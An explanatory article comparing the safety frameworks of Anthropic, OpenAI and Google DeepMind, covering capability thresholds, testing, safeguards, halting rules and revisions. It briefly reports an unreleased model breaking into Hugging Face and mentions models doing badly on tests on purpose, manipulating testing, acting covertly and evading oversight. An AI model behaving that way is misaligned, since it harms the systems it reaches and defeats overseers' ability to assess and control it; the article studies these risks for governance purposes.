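# Company safety frameworks for AI chatbots: what they specify, how models are tested, and how the rules are enforced

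## What is a company safety framework?

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe dangers it tests its models for, what level of danger calls for stronger protection, and who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). Companies began writing these documents in 2023, before any law required them, and they revise them often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026 and OpenAI's version 2 from 15 April 2025.

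Company safety frameworks address very large dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023) used similar figures in its first policy, and added that an AI model had to be the direct cause and that the devastation would not have happened without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the figures and refers instead to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chatbot can do real damage by giving one user bad medical advice, but that falls outside all three frameworks and is covered by other rules.

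### The model and the system around it

A chatbot's text is produced by a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that the developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the company's protections. Almost all customers, however, use the model through a system that the company has built around it. That system consists of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, filters that check inputs and outputs, accounts that the company can limit or close, and tools that let the model search the web or run programs.

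The system around a model can increase risk as well as reduce it. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were little more than chat windows, according to the company's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Models can now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long series of actions on a computer, and each new ability has brought new risks.

A framework has to cover both the model and the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for guarding future models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and many of its protections sit outside the model. Access controls would fit the protections to the customer, so a vetted safety tester might get looser filters than the general public. Automatic filters would score each request, and each reply as the model produced it. A lightweight model would then do a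 slower check of the text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. The plan also included procedures for spotting new ways around the filters and quickly blocking them. None of these layers would protect anyone if the model's weights were stolen, so frameworks also cover computer security.

### The documents around the framework

A company safety framework addresses how much a model could help someone do something dangerous, such as grow a dangerous pathogen, if it had no safeguards, and what protections the company must therefore have in place before releasing the model to the public. AI companies also publish other safety documents that are easy to confuse with it. The usage policy tells users what they may not do with the chatbot. Someone who asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen breaks this policy, and the company may close their account. Another document, which Anthropic calls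 a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec, describes how the company tries to train the model to behave, including how it should answer such a request.

The answers for a particular model appear in its system card, a report published with the model that describes its test results and protections. Google DeepMind calls its summaries "model cards" and publishes the fuller results in separate safety reports. A risk report assesses the overall risk from a company's models, not just one release. Anthropic made risk reports a requirement in February 2026 and has committed to one every three to six months. Each must cover certain models that only Anthropic's staff and systems use, and must explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

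New laws have led companies to write additional documents. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic also has a compliance framework. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Unlike most related documents, a safety framework restricts the company that wrote it. A usage policy, for example, restricts customers. The company can also rewrite its framework, and Anthropic calls its own voluntary.

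### The if-then idea

Anthropic built its first policy on what it calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. The company states in advance that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then certain protections must be in place. This lets it prepare for dangers that do not exist when it writes the rules but may appear quickly afterwards, without requiring protections that weaker models do not need. Anthropic also hoped that its staff would build the protections faster if they could not launch a model without them.

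The "if" starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a given harm, and by which steps. The company uses it to derive a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger protection. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set the threshold at the smallest set of abilities that a model would need. Google DeepMind calls such a threshold a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI has two grades of threshold, High and Critical.

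OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry show how a capability level triggers a required response. A model is rated High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then secure the model to a set standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. A model is rated Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete all the engineering without a person when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate protections.

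On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the upper grade, which none of its earlier models had reached. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. Meeting the threshold required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already slowed its work, partly because it suspected that a model might meet the threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) on the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. A security incident some weeks earlier also contributed to these decisions.

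Both halves of this "if-then" idea have proved harder than they look. The "if" is hard because test results can be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In doubtful cases the company has chosen caution, as in May 2025, when it switched on the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

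Some of the protections that a framework calls for are hard for a company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a report on the security of model weights by RAND, an American research institute, which judged the highest level of protection, against the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". In version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, Anthropic therefore removed its most demanding measures from its own commitments. For each threshold, a table now lists the protections that the company plans whatever its rivals do, alongside more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

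This argument has some merit, but every developer can make it about every other, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic partly addresses this worry with two promises that depend on its competitors' positions. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition has been met.

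### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) published a version labelled a beta on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top" and says its example helped prompt the other two companies' frameworks. That is plausible, though they could also have got the idea from METR.

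At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signers that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two signers, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

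Most, but not all, of the twelve frameworks use the if-then idea. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, the exceptions being Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Cohere's framework concentrates on more immediate harms, such as malware and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also covers twelve developers, scores each on 65 criteria.

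Companies keep revising their frameworks, so a description of what one requires should give its version and date. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also finds that the documents have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Anthropic alone issued four revisions between April and July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework too, because it needed a broader approach.

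### Tests, safeguards and the risk that remains

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do if someone tries to get dangerous help from it. Its value depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. Too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind's testers therefore try to give the model the kind of extra software and computing time that people would later use with it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but said it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

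A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering, banning accounts or protecting model weights. Many filters are classifier guards, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs and block or flag dangerous ones. Attackers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help that its training or filters were meant to prevent. A safeguard evaluation tests whether a safeguard still works when someone tries to defeat it, usually by red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would. Companies do this with their own staff, outside specialists, automated systems and bug bounties, which are rewards for anyone who reports a weakness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions hundreds of participants in the company's bounty programme.

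Companies need both capability evaluations and safeguard tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. A model that shows dangerous capabilities may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. Weak safeguards may not lead to serious harm if the model lacks knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

These frameworks frequently use two measures of risk, and a company can look much better on one than on the other. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. Google DeepMind considers both. It reasons that if the public can already use similarly capable models with few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release even as the total risk rises. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in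 absolute terms, even if its own contribution is fairly small.

In the most serious situations, a company may write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind prepares one when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

### One model, from training to retesting

Safety work starts while a model is still in training. Developers test intermediate versions, and the tests are themselves risky because a model with strong hacking skills could do harm from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, therefore begins with the research stage, when the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. The next stage is often internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use a model before any public release.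 At this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely.

Before the first public release, the company compares the model's abilities with its thresholds. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which should go off while a model is still some way short of a Critical Capability Level. If the model has reached none of these levels, Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable. If it has reached one, staff apply safeguards, check how well they work and assess the remaining risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about the release, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

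If the company judges the risk acceptable, it releases the model, normally with a system card, and watches for misuse and failures. It uses what it learns in later tests and safeguards. Developers also keep training the model and releasing new versions. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment when a version has meaningful new abilities that the company believes could undermine its reasons for judging the risk acceptable, rather than for every version.

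## What does a typical framework specify?

Most frameworks cover similar topics but differ a lot in how specific they are. METR compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and found nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. All but Naver cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine state when they will test. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests.

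These counts show only whether a framework includes an element. The wording determines how much that element commits the company to do. The counts include version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which the companies have since replaced.

### Risks and thresholds

A company must first decide which dangers it will look for. METR found that the three most commonly listed are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research matters because it could bring on all the other dangers much faster.

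OpenAI gives the clearest rule for choosing which abilities to track. It tracks an ability only if the ability could plausibly lead to harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe and testers can measure it. The harm must also be something people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these conditions. Nuclear weapons do not, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information, so OpenAI lists them as a subject for further research. Google DeepMind gives a much looser explanation, saying that it chose the areas where early research suggests serious risks are most likely to arise.

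The choice matters. Anthropic's current table of thresholds omits cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, had at least listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation.

A threshold then sets how much ability is too much. Some thresholds are fairly easy to measure. Under one of OpenAI's tests, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is much vaguer. The model must give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Two sensible testers could disagree about whether the same results meet that threshold.

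### Security and safeguards

Rules on weight security cover who might steal a model and how to stop them. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, using RAND's scale. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a state. The added measures might include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats and staff who can respond to attacks at any hour. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

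That is precise, but Google DeepMind has a wide exception that lets it accept weaker security if it judges the level adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. Anthropic's policy is itself vague. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises "a number of noteworthy security controls" and leaves the details to a separate announcement.

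Safeguards for release are meant to keep the public from using a dangerous ability that the model already has. Anthropic specifies these safeguards more precisely than OpenAI does. It promises classifier guards at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, a standard that a tester with the right access could check. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It gives examples in an appendix, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist.

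Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the safeguard sections generally don't say how confident OpenAI must be that the measures work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is mostly fair. OpenAI promises to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it doesn't publish those standards in the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether they are demanding.

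Some of OpenAI's rules are precise. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and accepts about 20% more computing work to run it. The company now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system had not been running on an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

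### When work must stop

A halting clause sets out what staff must do if a model gains a dangerous ability before the protections are ready. The most direct is OpenAI's, which requires development to halt at the Critical level until the company has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. The trigger is clear, but the condition for resuming is weaker than it sounds, because a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. OpenAI separately requires working safeguards during development, held to the same "sufficiently minimize" standard.

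OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached Critical, but it still linked to the April 2025 version, which contains no Critical standard. It discussed Astra's safeguards in the announcement instead.

Google DeepMind's framework has no separate clause on halting. The company may go ahead with a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, it requires safeguards such as filters only for release outside the company, and further development depends only on security. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, and elsewhere writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

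### How hard and how often to test

Rules on elicitation set how hard testers must try to bring out a model's capabilities. OpenAI promises to test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further, because attackers could do the same.

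Anthropic, by contrast, has made its testing requirements less specific. Its first policy included figures, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic removed them in October 2024 because, it said, new research can make a specific method out of date. It instead asked its testers to match the effort it expects from attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, but sets no minimum.

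A framework also has to specify when testing is due. Anthropic's version 2.2 had an unusually exact rule that called for full testing when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or when six months of improvements in training and elicitation had built up. (Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency, so tripling both multiplies it by nine.) The first policy had set the interval at three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of improving them. Version 3.4 leaves more to judgment, requiring a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

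Vague wording about which releases to test can have advantages. OpenAI tests any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. That can cover a new feature or a decision to publish a model's weights, even if the model itself has not changed, whereas a rule based only on computing power would miss both.

### Accountability and revision

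Every framework that METR studied has some provision for making sure that staff follow it. Anthropic must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, update its board every quarter on reports of possible violations, and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Google DeepMind describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined" but does not set them out, and it assigns approvals to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying who that is.

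Rules on revision limit how easily a company can change its own promises. Anthropic needs its board's approval to revise its framework, and must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise to review their frameworks at least once a year. None of the three has ruled out weakening a commitment, so readers' practical protection is being able to compare versions.

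### Three frameworks compared

The table uses the latest published versions. OpenAI has been revising its framework since August 2026 and does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
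| Thresholds | One for each risk | High and Critical for each risk | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Weight security | ASL-3 or better; for some thresholds, roughly RAND level 4 as a recommendation to the industry | A list of practices for High; no Critical standard yet | A recommended level for each Critical Capability Level, from 2+ to 4, with exceptions |
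| Safeguards for release | Filters at least as robust as its first ones; access controls; bug bounties | Must "sufficiently minimize" risk; examples only | Chosen case by case; a safety case at a Critical Capability Level |
| Halting | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; a halt to development at Critical until standards exist | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
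| Elicitation | "Significant effort" | Top settings, best tools, almost no refusals | "Appropriate" tools and computing time |
| Timing | Risk report every three to six months; extra analysis for much more capable models | Before any release that might reach a new threshold | Before a model's first outside release; again after meaningful gains in ability |
| Accountability | A responsible officer; outside review of procedures about once a year | An advisory group, company leadership and a board committee | Governance bodies that it does not name |
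| Revision | Board approval and a public change log | Review at least once a year | Review at least once a year |

Other companies' frameworks vary more. METR describes the versions in force in December 2025, some of which may have changed since.

Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gives no more help than other available tools might not meet that test. It promises to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. Microsoft grades models from low to critical and prefers descriptions to numbers because it considers descriptions more flexible. Amazon's framework resembles those of the three leading companies, but METR found no conditions for halting development in it. xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores, although it describes them as measures it "may utilize", and METR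 found no commitment on elicitation or on when to test. NVIDIA sorts models by their abilities, intended use and independence from human control. Cohere's framework has the fewest elements of the six by METR's count, with four of nine: security, safeguards, accountability and updates.

### Fixed lists and strong arguments

Companies have two main ways to decide which protections a dangerous model needs. They can set a fixed list of controls for each threshold, or they can require a strong argument that the model is safe enough and leave the choice of controls open.

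Anthropic has moved in stages from fixed lists of requirements to safety arguments. Its early policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls. In October 2024 it replaced many of the detailed requirements for ASL-3 with broader standards. Under version 2.2, for example, the safeguards on a released model had to hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a design that matched each level of ability with protections to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause.

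Since February 2026, Anthropic has described the argument that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that neither individuals nor small teams will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic says this will "likely require" precautions against opportunistic theft and safeguards that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet this standard continuously. It makes no such prediction about the thresholds for novel weapons or fully automated research.

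Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that if a model had a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody had noticed, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Critics can challenge each claim separately, and Anthropic lists some weaknesses itself, including the chance that its models are better at covert action than it believes.

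Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which protections will work, and because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Its own history supports this. Version 2.2 named ASL-4 as the standard for the next level of weapons risk and promised to explain later what that would involve, but Anthropic replaced the whole approach before doing so. A company that chooses controls too early may also spend effort on ones that turn out not to matter.

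The drawback is that compliance is now harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can check whether a company has installed a particular control, but what counts as "strong" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its yearly outside review covers whether it followed its main procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a risk report on time even if the argument in it was poor.

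Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. Still, it is easier to notice when a company deletes a specific promise than when its arguments get weaker.

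Anthropic has tried to recover some of this clarity by publishing a roadmap of dated goals. In February 2026 it set a goal that, by 1 January 2027, it would be at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was specific enough that a failure to meet it would have been clear, which is an advantage, but Anthropic assessed the result itself and does not treat roadmap goals as hard commitments.

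In practice the two designs overlap. OpenAI requires specific security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. For misuse, it instead asks staff to support broader claims, such as that users cannot get the dangerous help or that monitors will catch them in time. Google DeepMind combines recommended security levels with safety cases. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections as a minimum. Combining a fixed minimum with an argument for safety is probably better than using either alone, because the minimum is easy to check and the argument can cover dangers that nobody had foreseen.

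### What frameworks leave out

Frameworks address only very large dangers, so they exclude most of the harms that an ordinary chatbot user is likely to meet. A company can follow its framework perfectly and still release a chatbot that encourages self-harm, exposes children to sexual content, reveals private information, treats people differently because of their race, and helps with everyday fraud.

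Other documents cover these problems. Anthropic refers to its usage policy for rules against misinformation, hateful behaviour, incitement to violence and fraud. Companies' usage policies usually also contain rules on self-harm, child safety and privacy violations, while their privacy policies cover what the company itself does with users' data. OpenAI's Model Spec and similar documents describe how the chatbot should respond when these subjects come up. Bias is harder to address through rules for users because the fault often lies in the model. OpenAI treats it as a matter for research and product design.

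A few companies' frameworks cover different kinds of harm. METR found that Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and NVIDIA's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination.

Companies also change which harms their frameworks cover. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it did not meet the criteria for severe harm and that many of its problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restored it in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation". It also covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI has not yet worked out how to grade models for manipulation, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. Google DeepMind also lowered its threshold in April 2026 by adding "tracked" levels for harm that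 is significant but not severe.

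## How does a company decide that a model has become dangerous?

A capability threshold describes events in the real world, such as a science graduate making a biological weapon with a model's help. Waiting to see whether this happens would be too dangerous, so a company has to judge from other evidence whether the model would make it possible. How hard this is depends partly on how the company worded the threshold.

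### What the thresholds turn on

Most thresholds depend on who gets help from the model, how much the help adds, and how much harm could follow. The table gives the definitions in force in early December 2026. OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its framework.

| Danger | Company and level | Who gets help, and how much | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, High | Novices with basic technical training get meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 offered | A known biological or chemical threat |
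| | OpenAI, Critical | An expert gets enough help to develop something new, or the model does all the engineering itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or a weapon made without human work |
| | Google DeepMind, Tracked | People with low to medium resources get more help than they would without generative AI | Attacks that do "significant but not severe" harm |
| | Google DeepMind, Critical | The same people get the same kind of help | More expected harm "at severe scale" |
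| | Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, get significant help | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team gets a substitute for a world-leading specialist | New weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws | Attacks on a larger scale |
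| | OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws without human direction, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Attacks on well-defended targets, including critical systems |
| | Google DeepMind, Critical | Attackers get "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | More expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Faster AI development |
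| | OpenAI, Critical | The model works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth | AI that improves itself |
| | Google DeepMind, Critical (acceleration) | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
| | Google DeepMind, Critical (automation) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Much more powerful AI within a short time |
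| | Anthropic | The model can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress | AI progress that keeps accelerating |

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in unusually concrete terms. It describes a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace that specialist through the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, which at least gives testers a person to compare the model with.

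Companies also need a baseline for measuring "more help." OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past is sensible because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any of them crossing the threshold.

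Google DeepMind's Tracked levels mark a lower level of harm than its Critical levels. The company uses separate alert thresholds to give early warning that a model is approaching a Critical level. For chemical and biological weapons, the Tracked and Critical levels differ mainly in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". A post by a member of the research institute GovAI, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the company doesn't explain what that difference means in practice.

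The other Tracked level concerns a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches it if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI post rightly calls this definition "notably vague", but it has an advantage over most thresholds because uncertainty about the model is enough to meet it.

### Why a test score cannot settle the question

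Companies judge whether a model is dangerous by using proxies, or indirect measures, such as its answers to questions about laboratory problems, because they can't have novices try to build weapons with it and count how many succeed. Every proxy leaves something out. For example, a model might answer written questions well but be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

While models are weak, a company can rule out a danger much more easily than it can confirm one. Suppose making a weapon takes ten difficult steps and the company can test four of them. If the model is no help with one of the four, and a novice could not do that step alone, the novice will fail and the company can rule the danger out. If the model helps with all four, the company still knows little about the other six. To confirm the danger, it would need evidence about the whole process, including whether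 a real person could follow the model's advice.

Even ruling out a danger requires assuming that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model didn't do badly on purpose. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

Companies therefore treat test scores as evidence for a broader judgment. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It also dropped the numerical safety margin that its first policy had included, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the margin's size. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

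When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the protections for that threshold as a precaution. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly show that the model was unable to give novices dangerous help with weapons. It had not concluded that the model could give such help.

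Precaution is a reasonable response to doubt, but it has drawbacks. Filters that block weapons makers also block some legitimate biologists. A company also can't apply protections early unless it already has them. Early use was possible with the ASL-3 protections, but it would not be with RAND's highest level of security.

An alert threshold is meant to give Google DeepMind time to prepare. When a model reaches one, the company studies how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but it also means that an alert does not commit the company to any particular protection.

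Companies also find that they have set a threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those protections, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests.

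### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The automation of AI research should be the easiest of these dangers to measure, because the company can study its own work. Google DeepMind therefore plans to use information about its own progress. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas attackers might well try harder than its testers to get help with a weapon.

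Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that deciding whether a model has become dangerous is still very hard. Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and has reworded it several times since. Under version 3.4 of its framework, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

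Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration by four conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must also be at double the fastest rate the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues.

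"Double" means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive might not double the pace, since researchers may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

Under the July 2026 revision, AI tools that only offset a slowdown in progress do not meet Anthropic's threshold. For example, the easy discoveries might run out, so that progress would halve without AI, but AI tools bring it back to its old speed. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown and the help from AI might keep cancelling each other out. The company wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive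 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What the August report and METR's review found

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that the company had not reached a doubling. The overall risk from automated research stayed "low", but the technology news site SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. One problem was saturation, which happens when models do so well on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that this had happened to the company's best tests based on research tasks.

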